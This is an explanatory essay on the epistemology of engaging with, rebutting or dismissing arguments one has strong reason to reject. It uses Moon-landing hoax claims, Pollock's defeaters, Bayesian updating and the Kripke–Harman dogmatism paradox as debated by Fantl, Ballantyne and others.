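# Whether to Engage with Arguments You Have Strong Reason to Reject, and Rebuttal versus Dismissal

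## What it means to engage with, rebut or dismiss an argument

People often meet arguments for conclusions they already have strong reason to reject. They may read on a website that a government staged an attack on its own citizens, receive a stranger's two-page proof of a theorem that took specialists decades to prove, or find a pamphlet denying a genocide recorded in thousands of documents. How to respond is partly a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It is also a question for ethics, since people may owe something to those who argue with them, and for psychology, since researchers can measure how an answer, a silence or a joke affects listeners. Philosophers call an argument misleading when it seems to support a conclusion that is false. A misleading argument can be well constructed, and someone who knows that its conclusion is false may still fail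 to find the mistake.

Suppose a friend says over dinner that NASA faked the Moon landings. The friend argues that the flag moves in the films, and since the Moon has no air, a draught in a studio must have moved it. Platoff (2011), in *Six Flags over Luna*, found this argument in interviews with Bill Kaysing, who wrote what seems to be the first book on the supposed hoax, and in many later hoax videos. It is an argument for a fringe view, meaning one that nearly all people with relevant expertise reject, though 6% of Americans in a 1999 Gallup poll thought the landings were faked.

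You could laugh and say that only an idiot believes that, or you could say nothing. Both are dismissals, because they set the argument aside without giving a reason that bears on its content. Calling the friend a conspiracy theorist or asking what grade he got in physics would also be a dismissal, since it would tell him what you think of him but nothing about flags.

You could instead challenge the way he reasons. His clip, like most that the hoax videos use, shows the flag while astronauts are planting or adjusting the pole. In the film of John Young's jumping salute on Apollo 16, nobody is touching the pole and the flag does not move. Choosing only the few seconds that suit a conclusion could also make it look as if there were wind in a kitchen, if the clip showed a tablecloth that somebody had just shaken out. This reply is a technique rebuttal, because it exposes a faulty form of reasoning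 that turns up on many other subjects.

A topic rebuttal answers with facts about the subject itself, and here the facts are easy to check. Platoff (1993), in *Where No Flag Has Gone Before*, describes how NASA's engineers sewed a hem along the top of a nylon flag and ran a telescoping bar through it, since no wind would hold the cloth out. The Apollo 11 crew could not pull the bar out to its full length, so the cloth bunched into ripples that look like a breeze in photographs, and later crews left the bar partly retracted on purpose. (National Geographic's *Apollo 11 Hoax Photos* blames bent rods for the ripples. On either account the cause is the hardware.)

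That deals with the photographs. In the films the flag does move, because its lower outer corner hung free and swung like a pendulum whenever an astronaut twisted the pole. It kept swinging after he let go because there was next to no air to slow it down. In 2008 the television show *MythBusters* built a copy of the flag assembly from the engineering drawings and tested it in a vacuum chamber. With air in the chamber the cloth soon came to rest; without air it kept moving, as in the Apollo films. A chamber on Earth cannot reproduce the Moon's weaker gravity, so the test isolates only the effect of air, but the friend's argument is about air. He offers the long swing as proof that the films were shot in a studio, but it is what we should expect where there is no air.

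*A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* makes the same distinction, using the terms fact-based and technique-based correction. Psychologists have tested both on audiences.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The friend's argument can fail in more than one way, and the philosopher John Pollock gave the standard account of how. On this account, most reasons create a presumption in favour of a conclusion rather than prove it, and further information can cancel that presumption. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds.

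A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of Mary, who sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner then tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Pollock's example is an object that looks red. If you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not, you lose your reason for thinking it red. You don't gain a reason for thinking it isn't red, since a red object would also look red under those lights.

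The story of the swinging corner is an undercutting defeater. It shows that a flag can move without wind, so movement is no longer a sign of wind, but the story by itself gives the friend no reason to believe that anyone went to the Moon. For that he needs a rebutting defeater. *MythBusters* supplied one at the Apache Point Observatory, where astronomers fired a laser at a bare patch of the Moon and got nothing back, then fired it at the reflector that the Apollo 15 crew had left and recorded the returning beam. He may answer that a robot could have put the reflector there, which is another undercutting defeater. It is harder to explain away in that manner the 382 kilograms of rock that the crews brought home, which geologists outside NASA have studied for decades.

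An objection can also target a premise. The friend may hold up a still photograph and say that the flag in it is flapping. But two successive frames of Buzz Aldrin beside the Apollo 11 flag show every ripple in the same place, although Aldrin lowered his saluting hand between them, so the flag was not moving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of objection separately, as a defeater aimed at the ground of a belief, though whether an objection targets a premise or an inference depends on how one writes the argument out. The swinging corner refutes a premise if "flags move only in wind" is an explicit premise, and undercuts an inference if that assumption is unstated.

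Pollock's scheme is now widely accepted in the field, according to *Undercutting Defeat* (2021), though philosophers argue about the undercutting half. Scott Sturgeon holds that undercutting works only in combination with a belief about what one's belief rests on. In the dinner-table example, the facts about the pole would not affect the friend's conviction unless he realised that it rested on the flag.

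In this report, as in ordinary speech, a rebuttal is any reply that gives reasons why an argument fails or why its conclusion is false, so the term covers both of Pollock's kinds. His distinction is also different from the one between topic and technique rebuttals. The laser and the pole both belong to a topic rebuttal, but the laser attacks the conclusion and the pole attacks the inference. The complaint about hand-picked clips is a technique rebuttal, and it also attacks the inference.

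Rebuttal also differs from restating an opponent's case in its strongest form, sometimes called steelmanning. The friend has put his case badly, and a better version exists. In Apollo 15 footage, the astronaut David Scott runs past a motionless flag, and the flag begins to sway. Nobody is handling the pole, and the camera angle hides whether Scott touches the cloth. Hoax believers say he pushed air against the flag.

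Stating the argument this way changes the reply it needs, because the facts about twisted poles no longer answer it. It does not mean accepting the argument, and it is not yet a reply. Contributors to the *Apollo Lunar Surface Journal*, an online record of the missions, suggested six other causes, including kicked dirt and a static charge, and thought it most likely that Scott's arm had brushed the flag. A computer model, built from the published sizes of the flag and the astronaut, showed that his sleeve could have reached it. Platoff adds that flags in other mission films do not move when astronauts pass close by, although they should if moving bodies pushed air around. This is good evidence against the draught. The evidence for the sleeve is weaker, since the model shows only that contact was possible.

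### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much the moving flag should count depends on two quantities. One is the prior: how probable you took the hoax to be before the friend spoke. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence changes belief, combines them by multiplication once the prior is written as odds:

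posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* defines the odds of a claim H as O(H) = P(H) / (1 − P(H)). It defines the likelihood ratio for evidence e as L(e | H) = P(e | H) / P(e | ¬H), where ¬H means that H is false. The rule is then O(H | e) = L(e | H) × O(H). The probability of a claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

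Suppose the friend's flag argument is equally strong, so that a flag is three times as likely to move like that on a film set as on the Moon, which is a generous assumption. If you began with odds of 1 to 1,000 in favour of a hoax, the odds become 3 to 1,000, and the probability of a hoax rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. (The ratio and the starting odds are both invented.) Evidence of the same strength raised the patient's probability from 20% to 43%. Two honest people can therefore agree on how strong an argument is and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different priors. The rule does not determine which prior was sensible.

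Pollock's defeaters fit into this arithmetic. Once you know about the pole and the bar, a moving flag is roughly as likely on the Moon as in a studio, so the ratio drops to about 1 and the odds return to their starting value. The vacuum test pushes the ratio below 1, because studio air would have stilled the cloth sooner, so the friend's own evidence counts slightly against him. The laser reflector is separate evidence with its own ratio.

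### Belief, time and public reply

None of this settles whether to spend an evening on the argument about flags on the moon, or whether to say anything at the table. People often confuse the questions of what to believe, whether an argument is worth their time, and whether to reply in public.

Pollock uses two cases to separate the first from the other two. If the evidence is exactly balanced between two picnic sites, a sensible person believes neither to be better and picks one at random, because any picnic is better than none. If the evidence is exactly balanced between two diseases, and treating the wrong one would do grave harm but treating neither would not, a sensible doctor also suspends belief and treats neither. The state of belief is the same in both cases, but the right action differs because the stakes differ.

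In real cases too, whether people believe a claim doesn't determine whether they examine or answer the arguments for it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends having written 25,000 words on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. He had decided long before that the drug did not work, but still thought the evidence worth his time and a public answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose comment Astral Codex Ten reprinted in a follow-up, is just as sure that the amateur proofs he receives every day are wrong, but he cannot answer each of them at length. People can also leave a question open and spend no time on it. Alexander's example is the Kennedy assassination, where he thinks nobody needs to be sure whether there was a lone gunman.

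NASA's handling of the Moon landing hoax theory shows that whether to answer an argument publicly is a separate question from whether the argument is sound. For many years the agency published almost no refutation. Its managers may have feared that an answer would lend the theory credit, but Platoff thinks it more likely that they found it too silly for anyone to believe. Then in February 2001 the Fox network broadcast a documentary that favoured the hoax theorists to an estimated 15 million viewers, and articles answering the claims began to appear. The evidence about the landings had not changed, but the theory's audience had grown, and that can be reason enough to answer an argument that deserved no answer before.

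### Open-minded and closed-minded engagement

Someone who does take up the friend's argument can do so with an open or a closed mind. Philosophers define open-mindedness in several ways. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) defines you as open-minded toward an argument if and only if three things are true. Your feelings do not dispose you against being persuaded by it. You are not disposed to break the procedural norms of discussion unreasonably when you respond. And you are willing to be significantly persuaded if you spend real time on the argument, find each step compelling and cannot locate a flaw.

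The third condition is the most demanding. To examine the flag argument with an open mind, you must be prepared to lose much of your confidence in the Moon landings if you have found no flaw by the end of the evening. Being patient and courteous is not enough to make you open-minded. Fantl does not use "open-minded" as praise. *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* quotes his line that "closed-mindedness can be good and rational".

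Closed-minded engagement means examining or answering an argument without being willing to be persuaded by it. It can be attentive, and even kind. In *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness*, Peters, Turner and Battaly discuss Daryl Davis, a Black musician who has argued about two dozen members of the Ku Klux Klan out of their beliefs. Davis listens to them and answers with evidence, but he is never prepared to conclude that white supremacy is true. His replies are rebuttals because he gives reasons, even though his own view is fixed. A person can also study an argument with an open mind and never reply to anyone.

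The two remaining ways of not engaging are private disregard and public refusal. Private disregard means leaving an argument unexamined, usually without anyone else seeing. *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* (Battaly, 2018) describes Paul, who believes that people who commit crimes can never change, and who scrolls past any article that supports programmes to help prisoners return to society. Scrolling past the flag video is the same act, whatever one thinks of Paul's belief. Public refusal means declining to take up an argument where others can see, for example by turning down a debate or telling the whole table that you will not discuss the Moon. Onlookers will draw conclusions from the refusal.

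Fantl holds that in many ordinary situations, people who know a conclusion is false should not engage with arguments for it. Engaging with an open mind would put their knowledge at risk, and engaging with a closed mind tends to be manipulative or useless.

Alexander, who believed in Atlantis for years as a teenager, argues that people drawn to a false theory should get an explanation of the facts that impressed them. Mockery and silence leave those facts unexplained and lead people who might have changed their minds to distrust the experts.

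## Does knowing a claim is false entitle you to ignore arguments for it?

There is a short argument that if you know something, you may ignore any argument against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year. The conclusion can sound like plain stubbornness, but each step looks plausible, and philosophers have been looking for the mistake for about fifty years.

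### The dogmatism paradox

Suppose you know that astronauts landed on the Moon. In Harman's version, with the steps set apart, the argument runs like this:

1. I know that astronauts landed on the Moon.
2. If they did land, then any evidence that they didn't is evidence for something false, and so is misleading.
3. So I know that any evidence against the landings is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know to be misleading.
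5. So I should disregard all evidence against the landings, including any that I have not yet seen.

The same reasoning applies to your belief about where you parked your car. In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) uses "disregard" in a narrow sense, to mean leaving your belief about the claim, and your confidence in it, unchanged. The evidence can still bear on other questions. If Simpson's wife tells him that he is not typing while he can see that he is, he may ignore her on that question, but her remark is still excellent evidence that she can speak.

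Step 2 is true by the definition of "misleading". Step 3 depends on closure, the principle that if you properly deduce something from what you know, you know that too. Most people want to keep closure, and step 4 sounds like common sense.

You can't simply reject the conclusion, because doing so can lead to scepticism. Baumann's *Knowledge and Dogmatism* sets out a sceptical version of the argument that goes back to Peter Unger. If knowing a claim would make it all right to ignore all the evidence against it, and doing so is never all right, then nobody knows anything.

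### Harman's reply

Harman thought the argument overlooks that you can lose knowledge when you get new evidence. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book from the library. You can then deduce that if his mother, a reliable woman, were to blame his twin brother, her testimony would be misleading. But once she does blame the twin, you may no longer know that Tom did it, and in that case you no longer know that she is wrong. The argument requires you to still know step 3 at that point.

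Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* uses numbers to show how counterevidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose that knowing something requires you to be at least 95% sure of it, and you are 96% sure that Tom is the thief. You would lose that knowledge if your odds fell from 24 to 1 to below 19 to 1. The mother's testimony would be enough even if it were only 1.3 times as probable given the twin's guilt as given Tom's. If you began 99.9% sure, it would have to be about 53 times as probable.

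Most epistemologists accepted Harman's reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. The reply works for strong evidence you have already received, but it does not cover evidence too weak to destroy your knowledge, or evidence you have not yet met and could still avoid.

### Deciding in advance not to look

Kripke's argument was about avoidance from the start. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the principle he relied on: if you know that an action will lead to a result you want above all to avoid, you should resolve now not to take it. If you know that someone outside will shoot you when you open the door, you resolve to keep it shut. Here the unwanted result is the loss of a true belief. You know that Tom is guilty and that his mother could talk you out of believing it, so it seems that you should stay away from her. Harman's reply can't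 help, because you make this resolution before you have heard anything, while you still have your knowledge.

Beddor distinguishes planning to hear the evidence and ignore it from planning never to hear it, perhaps by hiring what he calls an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep it away from you.

Beddor argues against the plan to ignore with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you can see this tonight, you cannot rationally form the intention. Beddor concludes that you can't rationally intend to do what you know will be irrational when the time comes. If Harman is right, you know now that ignoring Tom's mother once she has spoken would be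 irrational, so you can't rationally plan to do it.

The bodyguard is more of a problem, because someone who never hears the evidence can't respond to it irrationally. Beddor answers with a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If you can get evidence without giving anything up, and you will respond to it rationally, then looking at it before you decide has at least as high an expected value as not looking, and a higher one if the evidence might change your decision. A traveller who is nearly sure that her flight leaves from gate G30 should still glance at the departures board. The board may be wrong and mislead her, but on balance she can expect looking to help. Graham Oddie later proved a counterpart for the accuracy of beliefs, so the argument also applies when there is no practical decision to make.

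Good's assumptions do not always hold for the arguments in this report. Hoax videos are not free, since watching them takes time, and many people cannot count on responding to them rationally. Beddor accepts that avoidance makes sense in such cases. His example is somebody who knows that he believes too much of what he reads on BuzzFeed, and so stops reading it. That is a good reason not to open a page, but it doesn't depend on knowing that the page is wrong.

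Beddor's answer requires you to consider the small chance that you are mistaken. Some philosophers think that people who believe something outright should be able to reason from it without considering that chance, and Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, tries to answer Kripke on their terms. Suppose you read in the *Times* that Arsenal won last night. A contrary report in the *Guardian* would make you drop the belief, but that gives you a reason to avoid the *Guardian* only if you think it might carry such a report. If you really believe the *Times*, you expect the two papers to agree, so you have no such reason. Salow compares the dogmatist to a schoolyard bully, who behaves badly because he isn't self-assured enough.

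Salow also has a harder case, in which you do leave open that you will find counterevidence. You pick up a suitcase and judge that it weighs 15 kg, give or take three, so you believe it weighs less than 18. You allow that it might weigh more than 17.5, and someone offers to tell you whether it does. If the answer is no, your belief stays as it was, and if yes, you will have to give it up. Since you think your belief is true, asking seems to risk losing a true belief with no chance of a gain.

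Judging the loss by what you believe now is a mistake. Asking makes a difference only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kg, and if it does, it could easily weigh more than 18. So if the answer would change your mind, you have no reason to think your old belief is worth protecting. Salow concludes more generally that you should stay open to evidence, even if you are very confident that no strong evidence against your view will turn up, because if it did, there would be a good chance that you were wrong.

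### Junk knowledge

Roy Sorensen developed Harman's reply with an example. He has just parked his car, so he knows that it is in the lot. He can deduce that if his reliable colleague Doug reports that the car is gone, Doug's report is misleading. Sorensen grants that he knows this, as in step 3, but he calls it junk knowledge because he would have to give it up as soon as Doug made the report.

Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, illustrate the idea with someone who says that if Mary comes to the party, he will dance in the street with his underwear on his head. He means that Mary isn't coming. If she does come, you conclude that he was wrong about her, not that he will dance. Sorensen's conditional about Doug is likewise only as reliable as his confidence that Doug will say no such thing.

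The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an auditor who expects a company to hand him a biased list of facts. He can ignore the list when it arrives because he has evidence about how the company chose the facts, and he still has that evidence after receiving the list. The auditor's position is much better than Sorensen's, and people are often in a similar position with fringe views. For example, you may know that Moon hoax videos use only the seconds of film in which an astronaut is handling the flagpole, and you can check that without assuming that anyone went to the Moon.

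Sharon and Spectre think that junk knowledge is often not knowledge. Doug hasn't made his report yet, but in other cases there may already be counterevidence that you haven't seen. In their example, adapted from John Hawthorne, Jim reads in the *Times*, correctly, that Manchester United won. He doesn't know that the *Guardian*, which he trusts just as much, has reported that they didn't. On Sorensen's account, Jim knows that if the *Guardian* reports something else, the *Guardian* is mistaken. But he believes this only because he assumes that the *Guardian* reported a win, and it didn't. His belief is true by luck, like that of someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock.

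Sharon and Spectre add that reading one newspaper cannot teach you that an equally reliable one would be wrong if it disagreed. That seems right. They treat this as a challenge to closure itself, because Jim deduced his conclusion correctly from something he knew. Giving up closure would be a serious loss, since so much ordinary reasoning depends on it.

### Entitlement and weak evidence

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio named the principle in step 4 Entitlement. In the version given in *Misleading Evidence and the Dogmatism Puzzle* (Ye 2015), anyone who knows at a given time that a piece of evidence is misleading about a claim could, at that time, ignore it when assessing that claim. Lasonen-Aarnio compares using evidence you know to be misleading to trusting someone you know to be a pathological liar.

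Her objection to Harman concerns weak evidence. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a coin is ordinary rather than two-headed, and it is in fact ordinary. It lands heads four times in a row. An ordinary coin does this one time in sixteen and a two-headed coin does it every time, so by Bayes' rule your odds should fall from 999 to 1 to about 62 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.4%. If 95% is enough for knowledge, you still know that the coin is ordinary, so you can deduce that the four heads are misleading. Entitlement then lets you stay at 99.9%, contrary to Bayes' rule. Harman's reply does not help here, because the evidence has not destroyed your knowledge.

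So anyone who accepts that reply must either give up Entitlement or accept that people may sometimes ignore relevant evidence altogether. Lasonen-Aarnio finds both options unattractive.

Ye gives up Entitlement. She argues that when you adjust your confidence, evidence matters because it makes a claim more or less probable, which it can do even when the claim it supports is false. Knowing that evidence is misleading does not always make it weaker evidence. Four heads make it more probable that the coin is two-headed, even though it isn't. The liar case is different because you have a separate reason to discount what he says. If he would say the same thing whether or not it was true, his word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and you lose nothing by ignoring it. Your only reason to discount the coin tosses is your belief about the coin. Beddor agrees with Ye, arguing that Entitlement contradicts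 Bayesian updating if people can know things without being certain of them. Giving up Entitlement seems the smaller loss, because most of its appeal comes from cases like the liar.

### Does knowing a claim tell you that all the counterevidence misleads?

Simpson thinks that the paradox fails earlier, at step 3, and that we can keep both closure and Entitlement. Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that a trustworthy friend might tell her later today that the teacher had cancelled it, and that she couldn't reasonably call the friend's report misleading on her present evidence. So she is not in a position to know that all possible evidence against the exam is misleading, even though she knows she has the exam. Simpson likewise knows that his wife's birthday is 28 January. If her mother swore that it was the 26th and produced a convincing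 forged birth certificate, he could not rationally dismiss her just because he had known the date that morning.

This would be an odd result if closure held without exceptions, since Elena can deduce step 3 from what she knows. Simpson answers with a proviso to closure, that a deduction gives you knowledge only if you have no other information that undermines your reason for believing its conclusion. Elena has such information, because she can easily think of reports she would have to take seriously.

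A sceptic might ask why merely thinking of those reports doesn't destroy her knowledge of the exam too. Simpson replies that you can know something without being able to withstand every piece of evidence that anyone might produce. Otherwise, hardly anyone would know their wife's birthday.

His account still allows people to dismiss some evidence. Someone who has studied the climate models, the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the alternative explanations can know that an oil executive's flimsy denial is misleading, and can disregard it. She is entitled to do so because her evidence is strong enough against this particular denial. Simply knowing that people are warming the planet would not entitle her to disregard every objection.

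It is less clear that Simpson can deal with the four heads. You may not know that all possible evidence against your belief about the coin is misleading, but you seem to know that these four heads are, and Simpson agrees that people need not adjust their confidence for evidence they know is misleading. This causes no problem in the case of the oil executive, who would probably deny the warming whatever the facts were. But it also implies that you need not adjust your confidence after the four heads, which is the wrong answer, so Ye's objection to Entitlement still stands.

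### Fantl's argument for a closed mind

Most philosophers treat the conclusion of the paradox as a sign that something has gone wrong. Fantl (2024) accepts that conclusion in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, at least for some of the things people know. His argument has three steps.

1. You can know that a controversial claim is true even after you have spent time on an argument against it, found every step compelling and failed to find a hole.
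2. When you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason for doing.
3. That an argument is misleading is, in standard situations, a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

You can act on what you know. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink it, and you don't need to calculate the odds that it is gin. You also have reason to disregard an argument if it is misleading. If Fantl told you he was disregarding an argument because it was misleading, you might ask why he thinks so, but you would hardly agree that it is misleading and then ask again why he is disregarding it. Together these two claims imply a principle that Fantl endorses under the name Entitlement, which says that knowing a claim is false entitles you to disregard arguments for it.

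Fantl's example is the murder of President Kennedy. If you know that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, you should be unwilling to lose confidence in that when you meet an argument that he acted under orders, even if you work through the argument and can't say what is wrong with it. Fantl means this to cover vaccines, global warming and the existence of God, on which people would go on disagreeing even if they shared their evidence, as well as trick arguments against obvious truths, such as Zeno's ancient proofs that nothing moves.

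The answer depends mostly on whether knowledge can survive an argument you cannot fault. Fantl claims that it can for some arguments, and calls this forward-looking dogmatism. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that it happens. You can read an article by industry-funded scientists denying that smoking causes cancer, fail to see any flaw in it, and still know that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks you can do this because you are aware that the experts agree and that the article's authors may be biased. Fantl thinks you sometimes need much less than that, and that being an amateur can even make it easier to keep your knowledge. If Ballantyne is right, you are like the auditor, because you have reasons for discounting this particular article that do not come from your belief about smoking.

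Fantl's view is closer to Harman's than it seems. Fantl accepts that knowledge can be lost, and he says that amateurs may lose it when they learn that an expert also could not find the flaw in an argument against what they know. He and Harman disagree about how often an argument alone destroys knowledge.

The four heads are also a problem for Fantl. His rule forbids you to lower your confidence at all, which his argument can't support if Entitlement fails for weak evidence. An argument that survives an evening's scrutiny may be slightly more likely to exist if its conclusion is true. If so, you should be slightly less sure that Oswald acted alone, even though you still know he did. A weaker rule, that you needn't give up the belief, avoids this objection.

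### Is an open mind just a mind that keeps thinking?

Fantl holds that open-minded people must be willing to be significantly persuaded by an argument if they can find no flaw in it. Ballantyne suggests that open-mindedness might simply be a willingness to keep thinking. On this view, you are open-minded about the flag argument if you are committed to keep weighing it as new information comes in, without deciding in advance whether it will convince you. He even suggests that Fantl's open-minded person is a little closed, because someone already prepared to be persuaded has settled something that a more open person would leave undecided.

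Fantl replies with an analogy. Suppose someone asks whether you would rob a bank if you walked in and found the guard unarmed and the vault open. If you say no, you are not open to robbing it. If you say that it might depend on the number of customers and the amount of money, and that you will keep thinking about it, you sound willing to rob a bank. Similarly, someone who says "I'll have to see" about being persuaded is already willing to be persuaded.

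He also describes a scholar who devotes her life to Zeno's arguments against motion. She thinks about them constantly but never worries at all that they might be sound. It would be absurd for her to say that she is completely open-minded about whether anything moves.

The scholar is the better example, because she satisfies Ballantyne's definition, or comes very close, and few people would call her open-minded. The robbery example is weaker, because the man who would "have to see" has told us in what circumstances he might do it, whereas Ballantyne's thinker may have no idea what would change her mind. The dispute matters little to Fantl's position. He points out that being positively unwilling to lose confidence makes someone closed-minded on either definition, and that this unwillingness is what he defends.

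### When you only think you know

Fantl's rule depends on your actually knowing that a claim is false, and he acknowledges that his book offers little help in working out whether you do. Ballantyne presses the point, arguing that people who disagree about a controversial topic often also disagree about whether anyone knows the answer, and that a person can know something without being able to tell that she does.

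Fantl answers that people can misapply any true rule of this form. For example, if a dish contains no peanuts, you can serve it to someone with a peanut allergy. That rule is true and worth remembering, even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients could kill somebody by trying to follow it.

The comparison is fair, but a cook can usually check the label. The friend who believes that NASA faked the landings thinks he knows it, and he can go through the five steps of the paradox with his own belief in the first line. He will conclude that the laser reflector and the Moon rocks are misleading evidence that he may disregard. His reasoning fails only because his belief isn't knowledge, and he can't tell that from his own point of view.

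*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* distinguishes two senses of "should". In the first, what you should do depends on facts you may be unaware of, so a driver who won't have an accident this evening doesn't need to wear a seat belt. In the second, she should wear one because she doesn't know whether she will have an accident. Kripke's argument shows at most that people who know something should, in the first sense, ignore counterevidence to it. To use the argument as advice, they would also have to know that they know. The paper defends dogmatism about what you know, provided that you only want to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones, and extends the defence to people who do know that they know.

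Fantl's argument still puts some limit on what critics can say. If you haven't answered someone's argument, it doesn't follow that you should be less confident. The critic has to show that you don't know what you claim to know, and nobody can consistently grant that you know it and then complain that your mind is closed. This doesn't help the friend at dinner, since nobody at the table needs to grant that he knows NASA faked anything.

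Someone who is unsure whether she knows has to rely on her evidence. Good's theorem concerns how confident you are, so it supports taking a free look at the counterevidence whether your belief is true or false, as long as you will respond to it sensibly. Resolving to ignore all counterevidence protects you only if you are right, and if you are wrong, it keeps out evidence that could have corrected you. The auditor's kind of reason is safer because the friend can use it too. He can check whether his clip stops just before the flag goes still without first deciding whether anyone went to the Moon.

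## How far an argument you cannot answer should move you

Few people who watch a Moon hoax video check where the editor cut the clip. More often they follow the argument, find each step plausible, and learn only that they looked for a mistake and didn't find one. That is evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far it should move them.

Suppose you are an amateur in a subject, give a claim in it a 1% chance of being true, and then read an argument for the claim. If the claim is true, you would find no flaw in the argument 90% of the time and imagine one the other 10%. If it is false, you would still find no flaw 60% of the time, because you usually miss clever mistakes. Finding no flaw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5. It raises your odds from 1:99 to 1.5:99, a probability of about 1.5%.

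An expert who also starts at 1% reads the same argument. She too would find no flaw 90% of the time if the claim is true, but only 2% of the time if it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 45, so finding no flaw raises her odds to 45 to 99, a probability of about 31%. All these figures are illustrative.

| | Amateur | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no flaw if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
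| Chance of finding no flaw if the claim is false | 60% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of finding no flaw | 1.5 | 45 |
| Probability of the claim after finding no flaw | 1.5% | 31% |
| Probability of the claim after finding a flaw | 0.25% | 0.1% |

An amateur and an expert can read the same argument, both fail to find a mistake, and correctly end up with very different levels of confidence in its conclusion. The amateur would usually miss a mistake even if there were one, so her failure to find one tells her very little.

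### Why an amateur can keep her knowledge

Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that amateurs can sometimes hold on to knowledge more easily than experts. He calls an argument apparently flawless if you have spent a reasonable time on it, find every step compelling and cannot expose a mistake. Let M mean that the argument is misleading, and AF that it is apparently flawless to you. Then

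P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF)

The amateur and the expert both begin 99% sure that the argument is misleading. The amateur would find 60% of misleading arguments flawless and 60.3% of all arguments of this sort, so finding this one flawless leaves her 98.5% sure. The expert would find only 2% of misleading arguments flawless and 2.9% of all arguments of this sort, so she drops to about 69%. If knowledge requires 95% confidence, as in the case of Tom and the library book, the amateur still knows that the claim is false and the expert no longer does.

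That seems to reward ignorance. Fantl replies that experts rarely end up in this position, because they see through most misleading arguments. On the figures above, about three such arguments in a hundred would stump the expert, and sixty would stump the amateur. He also points out that we take a proof more seriously when a specialist can't find a flaw in it, but our view hardly changes when a beginner can't. The specialist should give her own failure as much weight as we do.

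But besides the fact that she found no flaw, the amateur has the argument itself, which may contain strong evidence. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that ruins most people's ability to solve such puzzles. She happens to be immune, and her reasoning was sound, but she should still lose a good deal of confidence in her answer. The news about the drug is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable her judgement is, and it can require her to set aside what her reasoning seems to show. Someone with no training in statistics is in a somewhat similar position when she reads a statistical argument, because she has reason to doubt her judgement of it.

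It may look as if she should then set aside her own reasons too. Fantl thinks she needn't if they are of a kind she can judge. Somebody who can't assess climate data may meet a maverick scientist's case against human-caused warming and find nothing wrong with it. Her own belief rests on the agreement of the experts, and she has been weighing people's testimony all her life. (Not everyone weighs it well. Fantl cites Stanford researchers who found in 2016 that students from middle school to college were poor at asking who was behind a website.)

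Fantl adapts a harder case from Todd Dilling. A surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist, and you know this because she told you. Then, in the company doctor's office, you see your X-ray with a circle round the bone and a note reading "No visible fracture". You look, and you can't see one either. Because you have no skill with X-rays, Fantl's principle seems to allow that you still know the bone is broken, but plainly you no longer do.

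His answer is that if the bone is broken, it is surprising that such an X-ray exists, and this surprise is evidence whether or not you can read the film. A persuasive case for the other side of a controversial subject isn't surprising, because you already expected somebody to have one. Similarly, if you knew that the company doctor would find something reassuring to show you whatever the state of your wrist, the X-ray shouldn't worry you.

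By the same reasoning, finding a flaw in an argument is sometimes only weak evidence that the argument is misleading. Someone determined to keep a belief may find fault with 95% of the misleading arguments against it and 90% of the sound ones, so when she finds fault with one, she learns almost nothing about whether it is sound.

### Ballantyne's doubt

Ballantyne, in *Introduction to a Symposium on The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), says that this defence of amateurs fails if they reflect on their own situation. As Fantl retells the objection, the amateur should notice that an expert who found the argument flawless would become less confident, and should become less confident too. Fantl replies that the amateur can instead reason that the argument was always going to look good to her, and that since she still knows its conclusion is false, an expert could presumably say where it goes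 wrong.

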